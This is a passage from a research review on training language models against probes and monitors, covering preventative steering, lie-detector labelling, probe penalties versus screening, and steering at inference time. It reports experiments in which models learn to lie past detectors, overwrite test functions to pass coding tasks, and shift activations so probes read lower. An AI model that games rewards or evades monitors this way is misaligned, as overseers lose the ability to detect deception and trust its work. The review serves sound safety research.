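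Training does not reward a lower probe score here, which removes one source of pressure to evade the probe. But the model can still relearn a concept that helps with the task along a different direction, as happens in Fel and colleagues' linear model.

More hopefully, the same model predicts that the old monitor would give the same scores after the deletion stops if it is a probe on exactly the deleted direction, because the weights that write the concept along that direction receive no gradient. However, the model's behaviour may come to depend on the new copy of the concept, which the probe doesn't read. In a residual network, the old scores could change too, because only the last block before the deletion has this protection and earlier blocks can still write to the deleted direction.

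### Adding a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds the unwanted trait during training instead of penalizing it. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), Grant, Gillioz and colleagues studied how the method works, mainly by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" responses.

They first prompted a model to give evil and non-evil answers, and took the difference of means between the two as a trait vector v. During fine-tuning, they added a multiple of it at one layer, for every token:

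h̃ = h + εv

They computed the usual next-token loss with h̃ in place of h, updated the weights, and removed the vector after training.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe steering a model towards a trait during training as "explaining away" the trait. Suppose two answers are equally correct but one is flattering, and the data favours the flattering one by 4 to 1. A model that starts at even odds has to raise the log-odds of the flattering answer by log 4, or about 1.4. If steering with a vector already makes that answer four times as likely, the model fits the data without changing its weights, and it returns to even odds when the developer removes the vector. Concept ablation, by contrast, prevents the model from using a concept, but the concept remains just as useful for fitting the data.

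Removing the incentive to learn a trait might create less pressure to hide it than a probe penalty does. Under a probe penalty, the data can reward a trait while the penalty punishes the internal activity that reveals it, and the model can satisfy both by keeping the trait and representing it differently. With the right amount of steering, the data no longer rewards the trait, which removes the pressure to hide it.

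The amount matters a lot. Suppose the model fits the data best when an activation's coordinate along the trait vector is 5, and the loss is half the squared difference from that value. The model's own coordinate is 1.

| Steering added | Coordinate during training | Loss | Push on the model's own coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | Up |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | None |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | Down |
| 10 | 11 | 18 | Down, more strongly |

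Steering by 4 accounts for the trait exactly. Steering by more makes training lower the model's own coordinate to compensate, and with enough steering the loss is higher than with no steering.

Grant and colleagues found this pattern in the real model. The gradient pushed activations towards the evil vector without steering and away from it at the standard strength (ε = 2). The loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, and by ε = 2 it was higher than without steering. Protection still kept improving as steering got stronger. On a scale from 0 to 100, the trained model's evil score was 92 without steering, 63 at ε = 1, 33 at ε = 2 and 3 at ε = 9. Explaining away therefore can't be the only reason strong steering works.

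Strong steering can make a monitor based on the same vector less reliable. After ordinary training on evil data, the model's activations lay an average of 5.7 further along the evil vector than the original model's, but after training with preventative steering they lay 7.0 lower than the original's. Steering at the standard strength still left noticeable evil behaviour, so a monitor with a fixed threshold could score a partly evil model lower than the harmless model it came from. The vector might still rank evil text above harmless text, which an average can't show. Even so, when steering is stronger than needed to account for the trait in the data, training lowers the reading that an auditor would use, much as an attached penalty does.

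A model can also learn a trait through parts of the gradient that don't lie along the trait vector. When Grant and colleagues forced the component along the evil vector to point away from evil at every layer, without steering, the evil score after one epoch was 0.5 instead of 90. When they removed that component instead, the score was still 89.6. An auditor therefore can't assume that blocking one known direction blocks the trait.

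Preventative steering also has side effects, because it can block harmless habits along with harmful ones. When the evil training responses were also in capital letters, a model trained without steering wrote 99% of its text in capitals afterwards, while a model trained with it wrote 51%.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that preventative steering can also change a model's refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught them to hallucinate, while steering them with a hallucination vector. At the highest steering strength, the models still hallucinated at least 70% of the time. But this steering lowered the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard set of attacks, from 61% to 22% on Llama and from 72% to 4% on the smaller Qwen model. The hallucination data had probably weakened the models' refusals,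 and steering may have counteracted this.

Steering against sycophancy changed refusals less, and sometimes weakened them. On Llama, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, up from 8%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely changed in most of these experiments, so a developer who checked only capability would have missed the effect on refusals. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, and they measured behaviour but did not test probes. Because steering one trait changed how the models handled harmful requests, an auditor would have reason to recheck harmfulness and refusal probes as well as the probe for that trait.

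## Penalties applied through the reward in reinforcement learning

A model trained on fixed preference pairs can learn to evade a probe only from the responses already in the dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from new responses that it generates at every step (on-policy sampling). These responses can reveal gaps in a monitor that no example in a fixed dataset would.

If one response in 1,000 cheats in wording that a probe misses, a training step that samples 256 responses has about a 23% chance of including such a response, and 20 steps will almost certainly include at least one. When that response earns a reward of 1 and the other 15 responses to the same prompt earn 0, GRPO reinforces it strongly, because its standardised reward is +3.9 and theirs is −0.26. Enough of these updates will make the wording common.

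The model also finds honest solutions by sampling, so whether training ends in honesty or evasion depends on how often the model samples each and how much reward each receives.

### A lie detector in the labelling step

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) compared DPO and GRPO using the same labels. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations in which a system prompt gives the model some facts and a user asks about them. Each conversation has one truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, the facts include a glitch that recommended unsuitable content to an app's underage users, and the chief financial officer asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened.

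The experiment imitates a company with two kinds of labellers. Cheap labellers prefer lies that they don't notice, while expensive ones always recognise a lie. A linear probe at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5% of the data, decides which answers go to the expensive labellers. An undetected lie gets a reward of 2, a truthful answer gets 1 and a detected lie gets −1. A simulated labeller then prefers the lie in a pair with probability

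e^R(lie) / (e^R(lie) + e^R(truth))

For an undetected lie, this is e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. For a detected lie the formula gives 12%, although Cundy and Gleave state about 5%.

DPO trained directly on the resulting pairs. For GRPO, Cundy and Gleave first trained a reward model on the pairs, then had Llama write eight answers to each prompt for the reward model to score. They did not use the detector after the labelling, so GRPO could learn to evade it only through patterns the reward model had learned from the labels.

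With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate. When the detector caught 95% of lies, the model lied in 8% of its answers. When it caught fewer than about 70–75%, the trained models lied more than 85% of the time, and the detector used for labelling missed nearly all of those lies. With DPO, the rate of lying rose only gradually as the detector got worse, and it stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. DPO brought the rate below 10% when the detector caught about 90% of lies, but its worst results at realistic detection rates were no better than the original Llama, which lied in 22% of cases.

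GRPO failed at such high detection rates because the models had learned to write the kind of lie that gets past the detector. The average reward for lying can't explain the failure. If the detector catches a lie with probability t, a lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, which is less than the 1 earned by a truthful answer whenever t is above one third. A model that couldn't tell which lies would pass should therefore have stayed honest even if the detector caught only half of them.

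The detection rate also determines how much the reward model can learn about lies that the detector misses. Out of roughly 60,000 lies, a detector that catches 70% misses 18,000, while one that catches 95% misses 3,000. When Cundy and Gleave trained the reward model on the exact rewards instead of noisy preferences, GRPO produced deceptive models at somewhat higher detection rates. They expect larger models to need fewer examples too, which would make a given detector less safe, but they found no clear trend between models of 1 and 8 billion parameters.

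DPO used the same pairs, but each prompt came with only one truthful answer and one lie. Cundy and Gleave think this makes it hard to work out which features of a lie helped it pass. The DPO models seem to have learned mainly how often labellers preferred lies overall.

The detector caught 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 91% at a rate of 1%, but catching more than 99% required a rate above 10%. In the main experiments, expensive labellers corrected the false alarms. Cundy and Gleave also tried giving every flagged answer a reward of −1 without review, which would avoid most of the expensive labelling. In these preliminary runs, lying became less common as detection improved, but more common again once the detector caught over 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the wrongly punished honest answers taught the reward model what triggers the detector.

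The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, the rate of lying approached zero under a strong KL penalty and reached about 90% when the penalty's weight was below 0.05. At a weight of 0.001, the answers all followed one evasive template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". With a detector that caught 91%, the KL penalty mattered much less. The penalty favours honesty here because the reference model was mostly honest, and it would not help remove lying from a reference model that already lied.

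Cundy and Gleave report detector scores computed from the original model's activations on text written by the trained models. The evasion in their results therefore comes from changes in that text. Only one appendix figure, covering three trained models, uses the trained models' own activations, so the study provides little evidence about whether GRPO also changed how the models represent deception.

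The detector was still somewhat useful on the evasive text. In a model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies, the lies scored below the alarm threshold but often well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, again with more false alarms.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

*Features as Rewards* reports a better outcome from training with probe scores as the main reward. Researchers at Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false claims. While the model writes a long factual answer, one probe identifies individual claims and another estimates the probability that each is false. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the model receives the claim again in a separate context, where it can maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes, run on a frozen copy of the original model, score the retractions and corrections.

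The researchers also checked the text to limit evasion through wording, which a frozen copy doesn't prevent. The original Gemma judged whether each response was readable and whether it named a specific error. Unreadable responses earned −0.2 and vague ones earned 0, whatever the probe's score. Other responses earned the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95 for corrections and to at most 0.65 for retractions, which are easier to write.

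Training lasted 360 steps with a KL weight of 0.02. Every 192 steps, the researchers replaced the reference model with the current one, so later in training the KL penalty no longer pulled the model back towards the original Gemma.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate model with access to web search, graded the claims, so this result doesn't rely on the reward probes. But most of the improvement came from running the probes while the model wrote its answers:

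| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Inserted corrections made the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolved false claims | 13 |

These figures also depend on sampling 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and using the reward probes to choose the best. When the researchers recorded corrections without inserting them into the answer, the total reduction was 31%. The original Gemma achieved about the same reduction without any reinforcement learning, using the detection probes and inserted corrections. The 10-point improvement is the best measure of how training changed the model's ordinary answers. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so the improvement didn't come from saying less.

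The researchers also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. Gemini judged about the same share of the chosen corrections successful in both cases. In the single seed tested, the probes therefore still ranked corrections about as well after 360 steps of optimisation against them. Because the test used only rankings, it couldn't detect a general fall in the probes' scores.

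The detection probes, which were not part of the reward, also remained useful on the trained model's activations. When corrections were inserted, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all false claims.

One likely reason for the good result is that the model had an easy honest option. Before training, only 15% of Gemma's attempted corrections fixed the error, but 69% of its retractions properly withdrew the false claim. A model that didn't know the right fact could still earn a reward of up to 0.65 by admitting the mistake. The researchers conclude that this behaviour was easier to learn than evading the probes, but that further optimisation might change that.

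### Penalising flagged responses or leaving them out

It is harder for a monitor to stop a behaviour that another part of the reward encourages. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) set up such a case in *Steering RL Training*, with the coding task that Wong and colleagues later used to study evasion. Qwen3-4B earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correctly formatted code, but it can also pass by writing its own version of the function that runs the tests. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of responses. When trained without a monitor, it discovered the trick within 80–100 steps, and after 200 steps it cheated on 79% of evaluation problems.

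The benchmark compared a penalty with screening. The penalty subtracts 3 points from the reward for a flagged response. Screening leaves the flagged response out of the update, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

With perfect labels, the penalty kept cheating near 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Screening did slightly worse because it removed only successful cheats, so responses that solved the problem but also overwrote the test function stayed in the training data and became more common. With a linear probe, none of the three penalised runs learned to cheat, but one of the three screened runs did. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, two of the three screened runs learned to cheat, while the penalty still gave some protection.

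The failed runs show two ways in which a monitor can stop preventing cheating without any change in the model's activations. In one screened run, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens. The judge was much less accurate on long responses and began to flag nearly everything, including honest work. The few cheats it missed then made up most of the remaining responses, so each update reinforced cheating.

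In one penalised run, the penalty was too small to make cheating less rewarding than an honest wrong answer. The monitor's errors were simulated, and it caught 90% of cheats. A caught cheat kept only its 0.5 for formatting and a missed one received 3.5, so the average reward for cheating was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have punished honest answers more harshly whenever the monitor flagged them by mistake.

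These comparisons used only three seeds each, and *Steering RL Training* warns that a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion. A later version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added a medical task and again stressed the variability between runs. In the full study by Wong and colleagues, which used ten seeds and 400 steps, the standard probe penalty failed in most runs.

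The probes differed, as did the number of runs. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of cheating on similar coding problems and had an AUC of 0.99. The standard probe in the full study was trained on general examples of deception. On held-out coding problems, it had an AUC of 0.84 and detected only 51% of cheats at the chosen threshold.

Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on cheating responses from three earlier runs. Used as a penalty, it suppressed cheating both in repeats of those runs and in runs with seven new seeds. They then compared the probe's scores for the same text on the original and trained models' activations. The scores stayed the same in the repeated runs, but with the new seeds they were on average 0.32 lower on the trained model's activations, a shift at least as large as the standard probe's. The penalty had therefore made the probe less reliable for later audits.

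#### Errors that a model can learn

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a monitor's mistakes follow a pattern. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time by flipping the correct labels at random. These monitors did as well as or better than real probes and judges whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes, but it could exploit a real judge that is, for example, more lenient towards a response that explains itself.

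To look for such patterns, Wong and colleagues had language models compare thousands of cheating responses. Under a penalty from Qwen3-235B, 29% of cheats included an explanation after the code, up from 5% without a monitor. The share that printed labeled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Both features were linked to more mistakes by the judge, but only very weakly (correlations of about −0.03), so neither can explain much of the evasion.

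Four language models used as judges had similar accuracy before Qwen3-4B trained against them, but the more capable ones lost less of it during training. Qwen3-4B honestly solved 19.4% of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, versus 12.7% with Qwen3-235B. Letting the judge reason first helped Qwen3-235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

#### How much of the reward comes from the monitor

A weak penalty lets cheating continue, but a strong one gives the model a stronger incentive to learn about the monitor. Wong and colleagues measured the penalty's relative strength by dividing its average size early in training by the average of the other rewards. Runs with higher ratios learned to cheat less often (a correlation of −0.65). Their probe scores on fixed text also tended to fall further, though this correlation was much weaker (−0.24).

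In the most extreme setting, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped cheating but ended up writing only wrong answers whose activations scored low on the probe.

Screening preserved the probe's scores on fixed text but didn't always prevent cheating, which helps explain why the two studies give different advice. *Steering RL Training* found penalties better because it mainly measured how often models cheated. Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the monitor is a probe, because they also measured what happened to the activations. With language-model judges, which don't read the trained model's activations, screening had no advantage.

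Wong and colleagues then combined a lower alarm threshold, easier training problems, and either a stronger judge or a screening probe. They tested the combination on two new tasks. In the first, Qwen3-4B answered medical questions and could earn half the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The improved probe and judge each reduced such agreement by 22–23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

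In the second task, the model wrote short biographies, with double weight on the amount of detail, and learned to invent facts. An improved judge reduced this by 86 points, but an improved hallucination probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hallucinations in its test data but only about 30% of those that appeared during training. An earlier conference abstract by Wong and colleagues described reductions from 70–100% to 0%, which overstates the probe results.

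### A correctness probe as the only reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, gives a small example of an accurate probe that was not a safe reward. The students trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier, but without a forbidden file. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted with an AUC of 0.98 whether its answer would be correct. They then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward and a KL weight of 0.001.

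Over 100 steps, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run that started from a model with only supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

The probe had learned to associate correctness with a style of writing. In its training data, correct solutions more often used phrases such as "step by step" and "this works". Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven such features. Every response after the second run contained at least three of them, compared with 15% of responses from a model trained on real correctness. The correlation between style and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. In one case, a neatly presented solution came to 84 when the puzzle's target was 25.

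This is mostly text-level evasion, but changes in the model's activations could also have raised the score, because Yeung and Ramaswamy ran the probe on a copy of the model that they updated to the latest checkpoint each round, not on a frozen copy. They report one sign of such a change. After training, steering along the probe's direction raised accuracy by 8 points more than steering along a random direction, though it had made no clear difference before training. The test used only about 100 prompts, and the effect reversed at a higher steering strength, so it could easily be noise.

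Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the score from a program that checks the arithmetic. The program gives a wrong answer at most 0.1, so a persuasive but wrong solution could no longer earn a high reward. The model got 61.1% of puzzles right on its first answer, compared with 58.3% after ordinary training, a difference that wasn't statistically significant under their stricter test. When they used the probe only to choose which four of eight responses the model learned from, and the program set the reward, the model got 59.8% right. The probe did no harm in either setup, but it added little to what the program already provided.

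The project covers one task and one very small model, with one run from each starting point. It shows that a probe with near-perfect accuracy can fail as a reward, but not how often this happens.

### Why the experiments disagree

The table sets out the main differences. It leaves out Fel and colleagues' Countdown runs, in which a probe penalty made the model honest.

| Experiment | Honest option | Undetected bad behaviour pays | KL weight | Result |
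|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector catching 95% | Truthful answer, always available | Twice as much | 0.1 | 8% lies |
| Lie detector catching 57% | Truthful answer, always available | Twice as much | 0.1 | 93% lies |
| Correcting false claims | Retraction, 69% successful at first | About the same | 0.02 | Fewer false claims |
| Coding with a general deception probe | Real solution, 20% successful at first | The same | 0.001 | Most runs cheat |
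| Correctness probe as the only reward | Correct answer, 57% at first | The same | 0.001 | Accuracy falls to 32% |

**Detector accuracy and honest success.** These two conditions work together. Suppose that a correct answer and a successful cheat earn the same reward, and that a flagged response loses that amount. Let p be the share of honest attempts that succeed, m the share of cheats that the monitor misses, and f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. As a fraction of the full reward, cheating earns m on average and an honest attempt earns p − f. Honesty pays better when

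p > m + f

For the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, m and f are both 0.1, so honest attempts must succeed more than 20% of the time. Qwen3-4B's success rate on the coding problems started at almost exactly that level. Wong and colleagues estimate that it had reached about 35% by the time cheating usually spread, so honest attempts earned more reward on average. The general deception probe missed 49% of cheats and wrongly flagged about 10% of honest responses, so the success rate would have had to exceed 59%. Cheating therefore earned more reward on average from the start, before the model had learned to evade the probe. As the model learns to do so, m rises and honest attempts have to succeed even more often.

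The averages also hide differences between problems. On a problem that the model never solves, p is zero, and any cheat that the monitor misses earns the highest reward in its GRPO group. This may be why easier problems reduced cheating. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, raising the starting success rate from 20% to 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that learned to cheat fell from 100% to 60%, and cheating began about 70 steps later.

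An honest option isn't enough to prevent obfuscation if dishonesty earns more reward. In DolusChat, the model could always tell the truth, but an undetected lie earned twice as much, so GRPO still favored lies that escaped detection. The two hallucination experiments also differ in whether the reward encouraged falsehoods. The biography task gave extra reward for detail, which was easiest to add by inventing facts. In *Features as Rewards*, no other part of the reward counteracted the probes by favoring false claims.

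**The KL penalty.** A KL penalty on responses lowers the reward for unusual evasive wording. The two experiments with the weakest KL penalties had bad outcomes, but the penalty weights aren't directly comparable because the rewards had different scales. The best evidence comes from Cundy and Gleave, who varied the weight and kept everything else the same.

Which text the penalty covers may also matter. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applied a KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the prompt's tokens, not to its responses. Across three tasks, this kept cheating below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training. The method needs no monitor, so it creates no pressure to evade one.

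**Length of training.** The number of training steps is a poor basis for comparing studies. Yeung and Ramaswamy saw a collapse within 100 steps, while the reward probes in *Features as Rewards* still worked after 360. But Yeung and Ramaswamy used a learning rate ten times higher, and each step in *Features as Rewards* used 32,768 responses, which made its updates much less noisy.

The result of a run can depend on when it stops. In the student project's first run, the probe's score didn't clearly separate from accuracy until after about 30 steps. In the coding runs, a researcher who stopped early would have found only text-level evasion. But longer training doesn't always make things worse. When Wong and colleagues extended their runs on the easiest problems from 400 to 800 steps, cheating and performance changed very little.

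## Steering activations at inference time

Most of the methods described so far change a model's weights. A developer who wants less deception can instead use steering, which shifts the model's activations away from a deception direction as it generates each response.

### Adding or deleting a direction

The two usual ways to edit activations are also used in fine-tuning methods. If h is the activation at the steered layer and v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, additive steering changes h to h + αv, and a negative α moves h away from the concept. Projection changes h to h − (h · v)v, which removes the part of h along v, as concept ablation fine-tuning does.

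*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) states that if v controls a behaviour, adding v should induce the behaviour and deleting v should suppress it.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), a deceptive text has the activation (3, 1), and an honest text has (1, −0.5). The table shows how a probe that reads along v scores each text.

| | Deceptive text | Score | Honest text | Score |
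|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| Adding with α = −2 | (1.8, −0.6) | 0.6 | (−0.2, −2.1) | −1.8 |
| Projection | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | (0.88, −0.66) | 0 |

Adding the vector lowers both scores by 2. The probe still ranks the texts correctly, but an alarm threshold of 1 now misses the deceptive text. After projection, this probe can't distinguish the texts.

Developers often build the probe and the steering vector from the same direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scales each direction so that a coefficient of +1 moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it. A coefficient of −1 does the reverse. A linear probe placed just after that edit gives the average example with the behaviour the same score as an average example without it, regardless of what the model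 then writes.

### Why steering alone can't teach evasion

In the training experiments, models learned to evade probes because an optimiser kept weight changes that improved a score. Steering does not change the weights, and in an ordinary language model only the weights persist between conversations, so the model stays the same however many responses are steered. When the developer turns steering off, every text gets exactly the probe score it had before.

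This argument is sound but incomplete, because a model can still react to steering within a single response, as the text it has already written becomes part of its input. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain ordinary topics while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by discussing body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability while the steering was still on. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. Adding an instruction to return to the topic raised Llama's rate to 14.8%.

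Most of these restarts seem to be reactions to the text. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself even more often, in 7–13.5% of cases. But the preceding on-topic text explained only about half of the model's tendency to stay on topic after a restart. This behavior doesn't carry over to a new conversation, so it isn't learned evasion, though it could weaken steering that a developer uses for safety.

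The developer can also optimise against the probe when choosing steering settings. If they try 100 combinations of layer and strength and keep the one with the lowest probe score, they may pick a setting that lowers the score without improving the model's behaviour. Choosing the setting based on the model's behaviour avoids this.

The argument also fails once a developer trains on steered responses. Next-token training would teach the unsteered model to write like the steered one. If the developer kept only responses with low probe scores, the model would also learn any wording that the probe misses.

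### What later layers do with the edit

A network can partly undo an edit to its activations even when its weights are fixed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how later layers responded. Often another attention layer did more to promote the original answer, while late layers that normally suppress the top answer suppressed it less. For edits at middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a middle layer normally adds 2 to the original answer's logit, removing its contribution would therefore lower the final logit by only about 0.6.

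The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and would have been an obvious explanation for the compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation in several model families when they removed single attention heads. It was incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect.

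These experiments removed the output of a network component rather than a concept, and they measured the effect on the next token. McGrath and colleagues did not determine whether later layers also restore the missing features, which matters more for a probe. Linear readability returned after LEACE, which suggests that later layers can sometimes restore them.

*Stories in Space* (2026) tracked the effect of steering through the layers more directly, by steering a model towards happiness and running probes throughout the network. The effect of steering one layer vanished within a few layers and the model's behaviour didn't change, but the effect of steering eight consecutive layers lasted to the output.

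Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They found that natural activations lie in certain regions, and that later layers pull nearby activations towards those regions. A weak push would then fade, but one strong enough to reach another region would last. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers occupied different regions, and moving a single token's activation into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

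In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a steering vector as large as the natural difference between two tasks had almost no effect, and only a much larger one changed the answer. Steering that works may therefore produce activations unlike any in the probe's training data, which would be another problem for monitoring.

### Where to put the probe

*ContextEcho* (2026) shows that a probe can mislead after the edit. The paper studied how models drift away from their usual assistant style during long coding sessions. The researchers steered Qwen3-32B back along a direction associated with that style. As they increased the steering strength, the activations moved back towards the assistant's normal range, but a separate model that judged the answers found no recovery in style. Adding the vector had improved the probe's reading without changing the behaviour.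 The researchers tested only one layer and three steering strengths.

The developer can avoid this simply by running probes on activations that steering hasn't changed. Each layer takes its input only from the layers below it, so for a given text, an edit at layer 20 doesn't change the activations at layers 1 to 19, even at later tokens. A probe at layer 15 therefore gives the same score as it would without steering. At layer 20 itself, the developer can run the probe just before making the edit. For probes at higher layers, the developer has to run the finished text through the model again with steering off.

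| Reading | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below the edit, during steering | How the original model represents the text so far | Anything the edit changes higher up |
| Above the edit, during steering | The state that produces the next token | Real behaviour, if the edit shifts the score |
| The finished text, with steering off | How the original model represents the steered answer, at any layer | The steered model's state when it wrote the answer |
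| A new answer, with steering off | What the model would have written without steering | Problems that steering introduces |

Suppose a model steered away from deception makes a false claim. An unsteered pass might flag the claim because the original model represents it as false. But the steering may have disrupted the model's recall and caused an honest mistake, which the unsteered reading can't distinguish from a lie.

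A new unsteered answer is most useful as a control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) generated answers at several steering strengths, including zero, and always chose the most likely next token so that any difference between the answers came from the steering.

### The costs of steering

Keeping the monitor intact helps less if steering controls the model poorly. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared steering with DPO on the same amount of safety data, averaging over three models. One jailbreak prompt (a prompt designed to get around refusals) succeeded 41% of the time on the original models and 3% after DPO. Two simple steering methods left the success rate at 41%. Flow-based steering, a more complex method, reduced it to 31%, but lowered the MMLU score from 66% to 62% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 28%. DPO caused about as many of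 these refusals as flow-based steering, and much of its protection disappeared after further fine-tuning on harmless data.

Stronger steering doesn't necessarily help. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. As they increased the steering strength, the target trait usually became more pronounced and then weaker, while the answers kept getting worse. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 across all trials, compared with about 88 when they prompted for the behaviour instead.

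Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tried to limit this damage by choosing the strongest useful steering that lowered scores on three benchmarks by at most a set number of points. The search covered seven behaviours, in both directions, on four models. With a limit of one point, 32 of the 56 combinations had no usable setting, and only 9 of the other 24 met all the criteria on new data. The strict statistical test may explain some of these failures. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 settings met the criteria.

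Steering caused other losses that those three benchmarks did not measure. At the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, fell by 10 points on average, though the test was small and the drop was clear in only 14 of 56 conditions. Steering also worked less well on open-ended answers than on the multiple-choice questions Raj used to select the settings. Sycophancy moved in the intended direction, but hallucination rose slightly whether Raj steered towards it or away from it.

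Steering one behaviour can also weaken refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) traced changes in jailbreak success to interference with refusal, and found more refusals of harmless requests. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that steering made every type of jailbreak it tested more successful. A learned correction to the vectors reduced this effect with little change in capability.

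In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) deliberately used steering to produce much broader harm. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then added the average change in its activations to the original model's activations. The original model then gave harmful answers in all 16 categories tested, most of which had nothing to do with code. A developer therefore has to check a steered model's behaviour broadly, even though its weights are unchanged.

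### Steering during reinforcement learning

The argument that steering can't teach evasion doesn't apply if the developer steers the model during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) compared this kind of steering with a concept penalty. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems, and allowed the models to rewrite the tests. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3.

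Without a countermeasure, both models first tried to rewrite the tests but wrote checks that their own code failed. They then attempted honest solutions for a while before returning to cheating, this time by writing tests that always passed. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, the models returned to cheating sooner. This fits other RL experiments, in which cheating spread when honest attempts rarely earned reward.

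The steering method removed any positive component of the activations along a "shortcut" direction while the model wrote its training responses. This direction was the difference between the mean activations for the two sides of a set of sentence pairs, none of them about coding. One pair, for example, contrasted closing support tickets without fixing anything with solving the problem.

Their penalty, called Advantage Modification, used the same direction to change the reward. They standardised the shortcut scores within each group of responses and changed the reward R only for responses with an above-average score z:

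R′ = R × (1 − α × σ(z))

where σ is the logistic function. They describe the score as coming from the prompt's last token, but all responses to a prompt would then have the same score, so they presumably used the response. A second version subtracted α × z from the reward instead. Both used α = 2.

The table shows how often the trained models cheated when they could edit the tests, and how many problems they solved when they couldn't.

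| Method during training | Phi: cheating | Phi: solved | Llama: cheating | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Steering while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Concept penalty, subtracted | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Concept penalty, multiplied | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

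Models that never had permission to edit the tests solved 15.2% (Phi) and 6.8% (Llama), so even the best method didn't recover all of the lost performance.

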